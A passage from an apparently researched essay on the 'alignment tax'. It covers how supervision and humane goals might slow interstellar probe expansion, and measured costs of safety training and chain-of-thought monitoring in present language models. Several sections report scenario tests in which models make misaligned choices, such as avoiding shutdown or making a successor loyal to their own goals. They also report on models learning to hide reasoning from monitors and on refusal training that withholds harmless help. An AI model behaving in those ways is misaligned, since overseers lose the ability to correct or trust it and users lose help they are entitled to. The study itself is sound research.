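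If a civilisation with no rivals flew 1 per cent slower, it would lose about 3 per cent of the volume it could reach, the same share that the humane second wave behind Hanson's frontier would lose. Starting late matters much less. According to Ord, the affectable universe shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year, or roughly three galaxies. Delaying expansion by a thousand years to debate goals would lose one galaxy in 5 million. A delay of 50 million years would lose 1 per cent, and a delay of a billion years would lose about a fifth.

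Ord points out that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the civilisation's chance of surviving until the launch, or the quality of what it does in each galaxy, by one part in 5 billion. A year of careful thought about goals would probably achieve that. So if the civilisation has no rivals, human slowness before the launch is hardly a disadvantage and may well be an advantage.

### Why nobody at home could supervise the probes

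Nobody on the home planet could watch the probes at work and step in. If a colony a million light years away finds something unexpected and asks home what to do, the answer arrives 2 million years later. By then, the front of a settlement wave moving at nearly the speed of light is about 3 million light years from home.

Requiring approval from home for acts or plans would greatly slow expansion. If probes move in hops of 10 light years and each colony needs permission from home before it launches the next ones, every hop at 1,000 light years from home takes about 10 years of travel and 2,000 years of waiting. At that distance, the front would advance at about half a per cent of the speed of light, and a rival that needed no permission would expand about 200 times as fast.

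People can still send orders without waiting for news. An order sent a thousand years after a probe left at 99 per cent of the speed of light starts 990 light years behind it and gains one light year per century. It catches up about 99,000 light years from home, roughly the width of the Milky Way. Colonies closer than that would get the order after they were founded, but a probe bound for another galaxy could receive it on the way. If Christiano's Alice took thirty years to decide what a good society would look like, her decision would reach the probes after about 3,000 light years, so for nearly all of the territory no machine would have to wait for her. Faster probes would travel farther before an order reached them. At a millionth below the speed of light, an order sent a thousand years after launch would need a billion light years to catch up.

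Communication in the other direction is much more limited. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2022) calculates how many messages a colony and its home galaxy can exchange before the expansion of space cuts them off. If settlement spreads at close to the speed of light, colonies in seven eighths of the volume finally settled can never get a message home. Only those in the innermost twenty-seventh can report that they exist and receive an answer. A colony in the nearest large galaxy outside our own group, about 6 million light years away, could exchange around 2,770 messages with the Milky Way, and one in the Perseus–Pisces supercluster could exchange about 70.

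Oversight on this scale would therefore consist largely of one-way instructions. If probes left home at 99 per cent of the speed of light, an order sent within about 160 million years of their departure could eventually reach every galaxy they reached. The senders would never learn how most colonies responded, so they could revise the goals but could rarely correct a colony that had misunderstood them.

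### Shulman's estimate

The best-known estimate of how much humane goals would slow expansion through space comes from a 2012 post on Carl Shulman's blog, Reflective Disequilibrium. Shulman imagined two civilisations that start near each other at about the same time in an otherwise empty region. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of people living rich, happy lives, and their rivals are called the Locusts.

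Both the Locusts and the Eudaimonians need probes carrying an artificial intelligence, star maps and a vast library of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of data. Instructions to eventually produce happy lives might add a billionth to that. The data are a small part of the probe, since the engines, shielding and manufacturing equipment might need orders of magnitude more mass and construction time. Shulman therefore guessed that the instructions would slow travel by only about a trillionth. While the Locusts covered 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, or less than four days' travel. Chance differences in the spacing of stars or in meteorite impacts would matter far more.

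These are guesses, but Armstrong and Sandberg's lightest design gives a similar result. They expect the AI and its blueprints to take up no more than a few grams of the 30-gram machine. If the data weigh 3 grams, a billionth more data adds 3 nanograms, or one part in 10 billion of the machine's mass. For the same launch energy, a probe at 99 per cent of the speed of light then flies about two trillionths slower. The proportional loss of speed is smaller than the gain in mass because, this close to the speed of light, even a large change in energy barely changes the speed.

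The Eudaimonians also have to put off enjoying what they take. If they stopped at each star to build a happy society before sending out the next probes, they would lose the race. Shulman has them expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then turn their resources to welfare, so pursuing happiness does not slow their expansion.

The most important part of the estimate for human oversight is a brief remark that the instructions could specify in detail what to produce, or could "simply require compliance with further orders traveling behind the frontier of colonization". The people at home could therefore launch the probes before settling what a good life is. They could give the probes a standing order to expand, hold what they take and obey later messages, and then spend thousands of years deciding. The standing order weighs the same however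 long they take and however complicated their answer is, so revisable goals need be no heavier to carry than fixed ones.

Probes that obey messages from home carry other risks. They have to recognise genuine messages, and a rival that could forge them might capture a galaxy without a fight. Whoever controlled the home transmitter in ten thousand years' time would also control the colonies, even if the people who launched the probes would have disapproved.

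The saving also depends on sending only instructions, without people's minds. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a gram of diamond, storing data at its physical limit, could hold roughly all the world's data and the uncompressed minds of the population of Britain. If the Eudaimonians carried that extra gram, their 30-gram machine would be 3 per cent heavier and would fly about 0.06 per cent slower, a slowdown hundreds of millions of times Shulman's figure. They could avoid this by sending the minds later by radio. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, likewise suggests that descendants might arrive at a colony as signals after the first machines have landed.

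### Patience, mutation and defence

Hanson replied to Shulman in the comments under the post, agreeing that a group which controlled much of the initial frontier could end up controlling much of the unspoiled resources. But he wrote that this "does require a lot of foresight and self-control," because the group would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else at first, and use its resources only once they were too far behind the frontier to make a difference there. Another reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person with that much patience.

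This seems right for the probes. It is less certain for the people, because under revisable goals they can send an order to start enjoying the resources at any time. A standing order to wait until the frontier had moved on would protect the expansion from their impatience, but only by taking away some of their control. The conflict is limited, though, because people can enjoy the stars around home almost immediately without slowing probes that left long ago for other galaxies.

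Self-control might still use up much of what the Eudaimonians hoped to save. Locusts behind the frontier would keep trying to help the ships ahead, perhaps by dismantling clusters of galaxies to build telescopes that could advise the frontier how to go a trillionth faster. Shulman accepts that the Eudaimonians would have to match any support that made a noticeable difference. However, such efforts become less useful as the accessible universe fills up, and anyone who wants the last galaxies for something has no reason to burn them.

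Sandberg's calculations in *Space races* suggest that the efficiency penalty would usually be small. Dust and radiation limit how fast a probe can safely travel, and the resources needed to reach that limit are tiny compared with the space it opens up. The exception is a contest between rivals who have both reached the limit. Each extra probe then adds a chance of winning if the competitor's probe fails on the way, so a rival that wants only territory would put all its resources into probes.

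Another commenter raised the possibility that some probes might lose the instruction to produce happiness through mutation, do better at the frontier and take over. Shulman expects copying errors to be many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things, since machines can compare several copies of the same data and use error-correcting codes. If, as he estimates, the instruction slows a probe by a trillionth, a mutant that drops it gains only a trillionth, so selection would barely favour it. Mutants that kept devoting resources to speed after the others had stopped would be more dangerous.

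The number of generations matters too, as it did on Hanson's frontier. Armstrong and Sandberg think two or three generations of probes could reach every accessible star, which would make the project easier to control from the centre. Hanson's scenario requires many more because he assumes no seed can travel a million light years quickly and reliably in a single voyage.

The density of dust in space may determine which of them is right. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that at 99 per cent of the speed of light, only about one in 31 probes would avoid a fatal collision with a dust grain on the longest journeys, so they plan for 40 per galaxy. The number needed rises exponentially with the density of dust. If there were ten times as many dangerous grains, roughly one probe in 700 trillion would survive. Settlers would then have to slow down, add shielding or make shorter hops, as Hanson's colonists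 do.

The same commenter pointed out that the Eudaimonians also need to be able to defend what they take, or they will have to spend it all on weapons. Shulman answered that interstellar distances are large, and that if holding a star for trillions of years proved too dangerous, its owners could at least use it up quickly. A civilisation that did so under constant threat might lose nearly all the value of its territory, even if it kept the whole of it. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature, and the universe is getting colder, so waiting might allow vastly more computing with the same fuel. *Space races* puts the possible loss from using resources too early at a factor of 10^30, though physicists have disputed the underlying argument.

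Sandberg assumes in his own model that nobody can profitably invade a settled system, because the owners could destroy its resources before the attackers got them. This threat should deter Locusts, who want the resources. But it may be less convincing from Eudaimonians once the system is full of happy people, since they would have to destroy the lives they built it to support. Machines holding a still-empty system in trust could make the threat more credibly.

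### A late start and a slow ship

Shulman's argument also depends on how far apart the rivals start. The calculations below use simple geometry to illustrate this. They assume static space, evenly scattered galaxies and two civilisations that expand in every direction, each keeping any galaxy it reaches first. Static space is a less drastic simplification than it may seem, because Ord shows that, with a suitable way of measuring distance and time, light travels in straight lines through the expanding universe as it would through a static one, except that time ends at a fixed point.

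Suppose that both civilisations travel at speed v and start a distance d apart, but one launches D years late. By then its rival's probes have already covered a distance vD. Everywhere on the eventual border, the rival's probes have therefore travelled vD further than the latecomer's. With equal starts the border is a flat plane halfway between the two. With a delay it bends around the latecomer and, far away, approaches the shape of a cone. The latecomer's share of distant space is

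(1 − vD/d) / 2

so it loses a fraction vD/d of its half. With a delay of 1,000 years, a rival 100 million light years away and speeds near that of light, the loss is one part in 100,000. A ten-year debate about goals would lose one part in 10 million. The delay happens once, and its effect does not grow as the two civilisations spread. If vD is as large as d, however, the rival's probes arrive before the latecomer has launched anything, and it gets nothing.

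Suppose two civilisations a distance d apart launch ships at the same time, but one's ships are slower by a small fraction e. The slower civilisation can win only places that are closer to it than to its rival by at least that fraction. These places fill a sphere with a radius of about d/(2e), which extends about d/e from the slower civilisation on the side away from its rival. The faster civilisation expands around this sphere and takes everything outside it.

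If space were infinite, any slowdown would eventually be ruinous. Because the reachable universe is finite, the slower civilisation can be safe if the sphere is large enough. The table compares the sphere with a reachable universe 16.5 billion light years in radius, of which two equally fast rivals would each get 50 per cent.

| Slowdown (e) | Radius of the sphere, rivals 10 light years apart | Slower side's share | Radius of the sphere, rivals 100 million light years apart | Slower side's share |
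|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trillionth | 5 trillion light years | 49.9% | 5 × 10^19 light years | 50% |
| One billionth | 5 billion light years | 3% | 5 × 10^16 light years | 50% |
| 0.1% | 5,000 light years | Almost nothing | 50 billion light years | 44% |
| 1% | 500 light years | Almost nothing | 5 billion light years | 3% |

Shulman's figure of one trillionth is harmless whether the rival civilisation is 10 light years away or 100 million. Against the nearby rival, a slowdown of one billionth would be disastrous. Against the distant one, a slowdown of one part in a thousand still leaves the slower side with most of its half. The Eudaimonians who insisted on carrying an extra gram of stored minds would lose about 7 per cent of their half to the distant rival, but the nearby one would confine them to a sphere less than 9,000 light years in radius, a small part of the Milky Way.

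These results assume that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which Ord warns is not settled science. If the acceleration turned out to be a measurement error, or if the dark energy that causes it behaved very differently from the standard model, there might be no limit on how far a probe could travel. In that case, even a penalty of one trillionth would eventually be too large.

### Rivals from the same planet

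Two factions of one civilisation start almost at the same point, so d is tiny compared with any delay. If they launched from opposite sides of Neptune's orbit, they would be about eight light hours apart, and a faction that delayed by more than eight hours would find its rival's probes ahead of it in every direction. A thousand-year debate would lose practically everything to such a close rival, although the same delay would lose only one part in 100,000 to a distant civilisation.

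The latecomer can still keep whatever it already holds at home and pick up galaxies that the leader's probes failed to reach. It can also overtake the leader if it spends the delay building a faster ship. According to *Space races*, a ship of speed v₂ that leaves D years after one of speed v₁ arrives first over a distance L if L/v₁ is greater than D + L/v₂. At nearly the speed of light and over a billion light years, a speed increase of about one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. A faction that also used its year of deliberation to improve its engines might therefore lose only the nearer galaxies.

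Sandberg finds that even when two groups start at the same time, the one with more resources can take everything if they can see each other's preparations. It sends the same probes to the same places and uses its surplus to make them slightly faster. If oversight left a faction slightly poorer after decades of compounding growth, that faction could therefore lose the entire race. This advantage lasts only until both sides reach the maximum safe speed, after which extra resources only give a side more chances to win.

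Good planning can make up for some of the gap. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources flies straight to a target 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group would need 361 years to fly there directly, but it arrives after 214 years by first settling nearby stars and using their resources for a faster launch. The richer group could have done the same, so the example mainly shows the harm of a bad strategy, which human overseers might prevent or insist on.

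A government could try to hold everyone to the same starting date. According to Hanson, this is easiest while the home system is still growing quickly, because later ships will be richer and more advanced and can overrun anyone who leaves early. That threat fades when growth at home slows. Armstrong and Sandberg add that a small group could escape permanently by heading for galaxies that will soon be out of reach. The surest way to stop the group would be to reach those galaxies first, so a civilisation might fill the universe with police probes even if it had no other use for the territory.

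People can therefore decide what to do with distant galaxies long after the launch, but before the launch they have to settle who gets them, through something like Alice and Bob's treaty.

### Whether there are rivals elsewhere

The argument for expecting fast rivals is based on selection. Hanson applied selection to colonists in an early essay, *The Great Filter*, and Buhler applied it to the values of whole civilisations. A civilisation that spreads at half the speed of another fills an eighth of the volume in the same time, and one that dies out early fills even less. Unless slow or short-lived civilisations are far more common, most settled galaxies should eventually belong to fast, long-lasting civilisations.

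This kind of selection favours speed and endurance, so it works against oversight only if oversight reduces one of them. On Shulman's figures, oversight hardly affects speed. It might improve endurance, if people sometimes catch a mistake that would have destroyed their civilisation. Carl Sagan and William Newman, whom Hanson quotes, argued that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves with their weapons, so only peaceful ones live long enough to settle a galaxy. Their argument requires every aggressive civilisation to fail, because a single exception could spread across many galaxies.

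In 2021, Hanson and three co-authors made a more specific forecast using a model of "grabby aliens", civilisations that expand quickly, visibly change the regions they occupy and prevent new civilisations from arising there. The model is meant to explain why humanity seems to have appeared so early, given that some stars will shine for trillions of years. If grabby civilisations soon fill the universe, no new civilisation can appear later, so our early appearance is no longer surprising. Hanson and his co-authors estimate that we would meet such a civilisation in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, and that each would hold between 100,000 and 10 million galaxies by the time it met its neighbours.

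At Ord's density of galaxies, territories of that size have radii of about 280 million to 1.3 billion light years. A slow civilisation fares better with neighbours on every side than with a single rival, because the other civilisations block any one neighbour from going around it and closing in behind. By the same static arithmetic, a civilisation that is 1 per cent slower than all its neighbours loses about 1.5 per cent of its territory, and one that starts a thousand years late loses at most about one part in 190,000.

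There are good reasons to doubt the model. It needs several uncertain things to be true together, including that travel between galaxies is possible and that civilisations which attempt it last. Our early date, which is used to argue for the model, might also count against it, because most observers in a universe full of grabby civilisations would live inside one of them and much later than we do. Intelligent life may also be as rare as Carlsmith guesses.

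The apparent absence of alien civilisations is weak evidence for that last possibility. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a civilisation which set out 5 billion years ago at 99 per cent of the speed of light could have reached us from any of about 388 million galaxies. None appears to have done so. Such civilisations may be very rare, or intergalactic travel may be much harder than it seems. In either case, a humane civilisation has less to fear from competitors. But other civilisations might also be hiding, which Armstrong and Sandberg consider fairly easy.

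A fast civilisation could be approaching without our having seen it. Ord explains that a front moving at half the speed of light would appear to approach at the full speed of light, because it follows closely behind the light it emits. A front moving at nearly the speed of light would arrive almost as soon as it became visible. People therefore could not count on keeping careful oversight until they spotted a rival and then dropping that oversight in time to compete. But against a rival that far away, dropping oversight would gain them very little unless it was slowing their probes.

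## Measurements of the alignment tax in present AI models

Researchers can measure the alignment tax in present AI models, whereas Shulman's trillionth is a guess about machines that nobody has built. Their results range from a halved test score to a slight improvement, depending on the training method, the tests and the comparison model.

### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, divided the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay written when ChatGPT was new. A performance tax is a loss of capability compared with an unaligned version of the model. A development tax is the money, computing power and researchers' time used to align the model. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between basic training and having a model aligned well enough to release.

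It is hard to judge how much a lower test score matters, so Leike converts it into computation. An aligned model that needs T per cent more computation to do as well as the unaligned one has a tax of T per cent. For example, a model has a 100 per cent tax if it always needs best-of-2, in which it answers twice and a checker keeps the better answer. Leike puts the tax at 40 per cent for a model that needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks. This is right if the four answers come on top of a first attempt, but if the first attempt is one of the four, the tax is only 30 per cent.

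The conversion assumes that more computation can make up for the loss. More attempts don't help with questions the aligned model always refuses, and they help with others only if the checker can recognise a better answer.

Leike thought that even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Customers can easily switch between models, so a supplier that is 10 per cent more expensive could lose many of them in the long run. He gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and found fewer users, though he warns that the products differed in other ways. The 10 per cent figure is a judgement about customers who can leave over a small difference in price, whereas a civilisation with its own star could keep control of it even if its machines ran 10 per cent less efficiently.

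He guessed that the development tax for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions, was roughly 5 to 20 per cent of the cost of developing GPT-3. Most of the alignment work would have been the same for a model ten times larger, so the percentage should fall as models grow, unless their makers also hire larger alignment teams, which he thought likely.

The delay for GPT-3 was about nine months. By the time of Leike's essay, OpenAI could produce a fairly good aligned model within three months by reusing data and code. Leike did not expect such savings to last, because more capable models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate, and aligning them requires new methods. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company accepts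 that its requirements "slow the pace of model releases". A pause like this is a one-off delay unless it also holds up work on the next model.

Leike also saw a way for performance taxes to compound. Suppose AI systems do the research needed to align each new model, and without any tax this work would take 1 per cent of the new model's development cost. A tax of 1,000 per cent raises it to 11 per cent, which a developer could afford. But if the next generation multiplied the expense by eleven again, alignment would take 121 per cent of the development cost. He gives no evidence that this happens, and someone might discover an alignment method that works for models of any size, which would make the research a one-time expense.

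### From InstructGPT to reasoning models

The performance tax is about as old as training language models to be helpful and harmless. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the first study of it to Askell and colleagues in 2021. When OpenAI trained the first version of InstructGPT, the model got worse at some standard tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI then mixed some of the original training text into the new training, which repaired most but not all of the loss.

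Later researchers found similar losses in translation, reading comprehension and general knowledge. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the best of several remedies was to merge models, for example by averaging a model's parameters from before and after alignment, but this still left a slight loss.

Much larger losses appeared in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested three open reasoning models built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained each one with five passes over 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Each refusal follows a long chain of thought in one dataset, SafeChain, and a short stock thought in the other, DirectRefusal. The table gives their results for the model s1.1-32B on competition mathematics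 (AIME24), graduate-level science (GPQA) and broader mathematics problems (MATH500). The last column is the percentage of 1,000 harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer.

| Version of the model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
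| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal made the model almost completely safe by this measure, but the model then did worse on all three tests than it had before learning to reason. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered the average score by 7.09 points. Perhaps DirectRefusal's stock thoughts taught the model to stop thinking early, but short reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites another study in which safety training with shorter chains of thought gave a better balance between safety and reasoning.

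The 7.09-point figure is less reliable than it appears. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the drop from 40 to 30 per cent means the model solved three fewer. Because the average gives each test equal weight, those three problems account for nearly half of the 7.09 points.

The other two models show how much the loss depends on how well the training examples match the model. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek32B's GPQA score by only one point. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because a related DeepSeek model had produced the SafeChain examples, so they resembled what DeepSeek32B would have written itself. But harmful answers also fell less, from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. LIMO32B lost eight points on GPQA and gave harmful answers slightly more often than before.

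The safety training took between 10 and 15 minutes on eight graphics processors, so the development tax was close to zero, but the performance tax was large. Companies that spend months on alignment may well accept a larger development tax in exchange for a smaller performance tax.

### Reducing the loss

In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduced the loss of other abilities by changing how safety training adjusts a model. At each small training step, the gradient gives the direction to move the model's parameters to reduce its errors fastest. The researchers suspected that the direction for safety partly overlaps with directions that affect other abilities, so learning to refuse also makes a model forget.

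Their method first computes gradients for a few hundred examples of helpful and truthful answers. It then removes from the safety gradient g whatever lies along these reference directions:

g′ = g − U(Uᵀg)

Here the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the reference directions. For example, if the safety gradient points north-east and truthfulness depends only on movement east or west, the model moves north. To a first approximation, a small step along g′ leaves the errors on the reference examples unchanged. The approximation gets worse as the model changes, so the method recomputes the reference directions every few steps.

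The headline "average gain" rises from 33.98 to 42.74 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.74 to 32.98 per cent on Llama3.1-8B. This is a poor measure of the tax because it averages percentage changes over ten tests, four of which measure safety. About 30 of Qwen's 42.74 points come from one safety test, where its score rose from 16 to 64. The table instead averages raw scores on the six general-ability tests, using the results for two-stage safety training.

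| Model | Before safety training | After ordinary safety training | After training with gradient projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 49.3 | 43.1 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9 | 51.8 | 55.0 |

Gradient projection removed about three quarters of the loss on Llama and three fifths on Qwen. Llama scored lower on two of the four safety tests than it did with ordinary safety training, and higher on the other two. In the one setup that Sun and colleagues timed, the method lengthened training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. It therefore replaces most of a performance tax, which a model would incur every time it ran, with an increase in its development tax. Both models had already been through their makers' own alignment training, so the "before" column doesn't describe unaligned models.

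Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervened much earlier. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied the training text about AI. For some models, about 1 per cent of the text consisted of synthetic articles, stories and papers in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. They then gave each model scenarios with a choice between two actions. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own.

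The extra reading cut the share of misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent. On material that the synthetic documents didn't cover, it fell from 40 to 6 per cent. Most of the difference remained after later training as an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the extra reading made misaligned choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model.

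The average score on seven ability tests fell from 49 to 45 per cent, or to 47 per cent when the synthetic documents came only near the end of training. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal tax, but as a fraction of the original score the loss is 4 to 8 per cent, not far below the 10 per cent that worried Leike. They trained each version only once, because each took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so they can't tell how much of the difference is chance. Their models were also far behind the best of the time, and choosing the right action in a short scenario is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

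### When alignment improves performance

The tax can also be negative. Leike reports that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The original GPT-3 was hard to use because it continued a text instead of helping the user. Leike adds that alignment training has sometimes also raised scores on standard tests.

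Small gains on single tests are common in the recent studies, but many are probably noise. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, Llama's GPQA score rose from 22.9 to 26.9 per cent after ordinary two-stage safety training. GPQA offers four answers to each question, so both scores are close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. An earlier study found that SafeChain improved reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues found losses on all three tests they used.

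Some researchers define the tax in a way that excludes gains. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* describes it as a sacrifice that safety training "will inevitably" bring. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a training method meant to improve safety without loss of general ability, sets the tax at zero whenever reasoning stays the same or improves. If researchers averaged such figures over many models, they would count random losses but not random gains, and would find a tax even where none existed.

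A negative alignment tax does not necessarily help a civilisation against its rivals. InstructGPT's advantage came largely from learning to do what users asked, and an unscrupulous rival can teach its models that too, while leaving out the refusals. A better test would compare two models that are equally good at doing what users ask, only one of which has limits on what it will do. InstructGPT's popularity is little evidence of how the two would compare.

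### Losses that ordinary tests miss

Mathematics problems can reveal whether safety training has damaged a model's abilities, but they rarely trigger refusals, so they don't show what help the model has learned to withhold. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, therefore used questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. They took four open models with between 27 and 72 billion parameters and made an unaligned copy of each by removing the internal direction that controls refusals. Another AI model, GPT-5-mini, compared the answers in six languages. The "safety cost" is how often it rated the unaligned copy's answer as more helpful.

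For most of the models, the judge preferred the unaligned twin more often in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai than in English. Protection against harmful requests was also weaker in many of these languages, so their users lost more help and received less safety. Qwen3-32B was an exception. The judge preferred its unaligned twin in 57.4 per cent of English comparisons but only 45.0 per cent of Thai ones. Thai speakers appeared to lose less help because the safety mechanism often failed to respond to Thai.

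Removing the refusal direction might damage a model in other ways, so Yoon and colleagues also trained two smaller models on data that differed only in a quarter of the examples, which were English safety data for one model and ordinary instructions for the other. The judge preferred the model without safety data in 57.9 per cent of English comparisons and in an average of 41.6 per cent across four other languages. This matches the pattern in Qwen3-32B, which suggests that the measured difference comes from safety training.

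Refusals explained only part of the safety cost. On two of the three question sets, the aligned models refused only slightly more often than their twins, but the AI judge still tended to prefer the twins' answers. When both models answered, the aligned one typically gave fewer practical steps and covered less. Three native speakers checked samples of the judgements and agreed with the judge about which answer was better in 88 to 93 per cent of cases where neither called a tie. But a preference doesn't show how much better an answer is, so a safety cost of 57 per cent does not measure the share of its usefulness that a model has lost.

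### The cost of readable reasoning

A chain of thought also makes supervision easier, because a second AI system, the monitor, can read it for signs of cheating or deception. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines a model as monitorable to the extent that a monitor can correctly predict some property of its behaviour. The paper's score multiplies the share of misbehaviour that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it does not flag. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent cases scores 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855, while one that decides by coin flip scores 0.25.

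In tests, reading a model's chain of thought worked far better than watching only its actions and answers, and models that reasoned at greater length were generally easier to monitor. Experiments on a family of models whose initial training differed in computation by up to a factor of a hundred showed a trade-off between ease of monitoring and total computation. A small model that reasons at length can perform as well as a large one that reasons briefly. The small model is easier to monitor, probably because it does more of its thinking in writing, but it uses more computation in total.

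OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the same work, calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax". It also uses the term for a small loss of ability, because a developer could have got slightly better results by spending the computation on letting the large model think longer. The summary's text gives no overall percentage. A hypothetical small model that used a fifth of the large model's computation per word but wrote ten times as many words would need twice the computation, which is a 100 per cent tax on Leike's scale.

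OpenAI trained each model only once and tested ability only in mathematics, science and coding. It also didn't count the time taken to write a long chain of thought, which would matter to machines competing on speed. The monitor needs computation too. Giving a weak monitor more computation improved its predictions, and they improved faster when it could read the chain of thought. Readable reasoning can therefore increase the computation the supervised model needs while making its monitor more effective with the same amount of computation. Asking a model follow-up questions about what it did also saves computation, because only the cases that need a closer look require extra.

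Keeping chains of thought readable may become harder. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, another OpenAI study, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that better initial training and some changes to a model's architecture improve its reasoning when it writes nothing down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. They regard both abilities as imperfect signs of monitorability, but conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

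Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* describes a recent architectural change that lets OpenAI's models think for longer before they write each piece of a chain of thought. The change seems to make the models more capable, but may also make their reasoning harder to follow. A developer that rejected it to keep its models' reasoning readable would incur a performance tax equal to the improvement it gave up. If similar improvements keep appearing, this tax could grow with every generation, which is the kind of compounding that Leike feared.

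However, developers may be able to train models to have readable chains of thought. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about its final output. The method improved monitorability in all three models tested, each of which had become harder to monitor because of earlier training. If the extra stage leaves other abilities intact, readability would mostly impose a development tax, which applies once to each new model and not again when copies of it run.

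### One measured loss, two forecasts

Applying any of these figures to a whole civilisation requires several assumptions. The studies compare training methods by their test results, and most of the methods teach refusal, which is closer to a value constraint than to supervision. The scenarios used by Tice and colleagues, which include avoiding shutdown, are more relevant to whether people could revise their machines' goals. But none of the studies measures the work of human supervisors or the time that machines spend waiting for them, and even in the work on monitorability the monitor is another AI.

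The tests are also imprecise. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which no longer separate the best models well. It also cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16 per cent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. A difference of one or two points may therefore not reflect a real difference between models.

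With these reservations, the SafeChain result for s1.1-32B can serve as an example. The model's average score fell by 11.2 per cent, from 63.40 to 56.31. Applying the same percentage to a civilisation is only an assumption. If the civilisation loses 11.2 per cent of its output once and then grows as fast as its rival, it stays at 89 per cent of the rival's size. If its growth rate falls by 11.2 per cent instead, the earlier formula G^(−t) gives its relative size after the rival has grown by a factor of G.

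| Rival's total growth (G) | Relative size after a one-off loss of 11.2% | Relative size if growth is 11.2% slower |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 46% |
| 1 million | 89% | 21% |
| 10^13 | 89% | 3.5% |

The two forecasts agree when the rival has grown about threefold, but they differ by a factor of 25 by the time it has captured all the light of a star like the Sun.

Even a trivial difference on a test becomes a serious loss if it is treated as a cut in the growth rate. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek32B's GPQA score from 55.56 to 54.55 per cent, a difference of two questions in a set of 198. A one-off loss of the same proportion would leave a civilisation at 98 per cent of its rival's size, but a growth rate lower by that proportion would leave it at 58 per cent once the rival had grown by a factor of 10^13.

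The growth rate would stay 11.2 per cent lower only if engineers found no better method over some 43 doublings. That seems unlikely, given how much of a comparable loss Sun and colleagues removed by changing the training procedure. But gradual improvement would still leave a large gap. If the growth came in ten equal stages and engineers halved the tax after each one, the civilisation would end at about 51 per cent of its rival's size. Three quarters of the shortfall, measured in doublings, would arise in the first two stages.

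## Experiments and field records of people supervising machines

Studies of the alignment tax leave out human supervisors. Experimenters have long compared people, machines and the two together. Companies and regulators have recently begun to publish records of supervisors at work on real tasks. The records show how much time and computing power supervision takes, and a few also show which problems it catches.

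### When a reviewer helps and when she does harm

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and compared each human-AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone. This is a demanding standard. If a doctor alone diagnoses 70 per cent of cases correctly, an AI alone 80 per cent, and the doctor with the AI's help 77 per cent, the combination counts as a loss even though the doctor improved.

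On average, the combinations performed worse than the better partner alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination scored at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's scores. The losses came in decision-making tasks, and results were significantly better in content-creation tasks.

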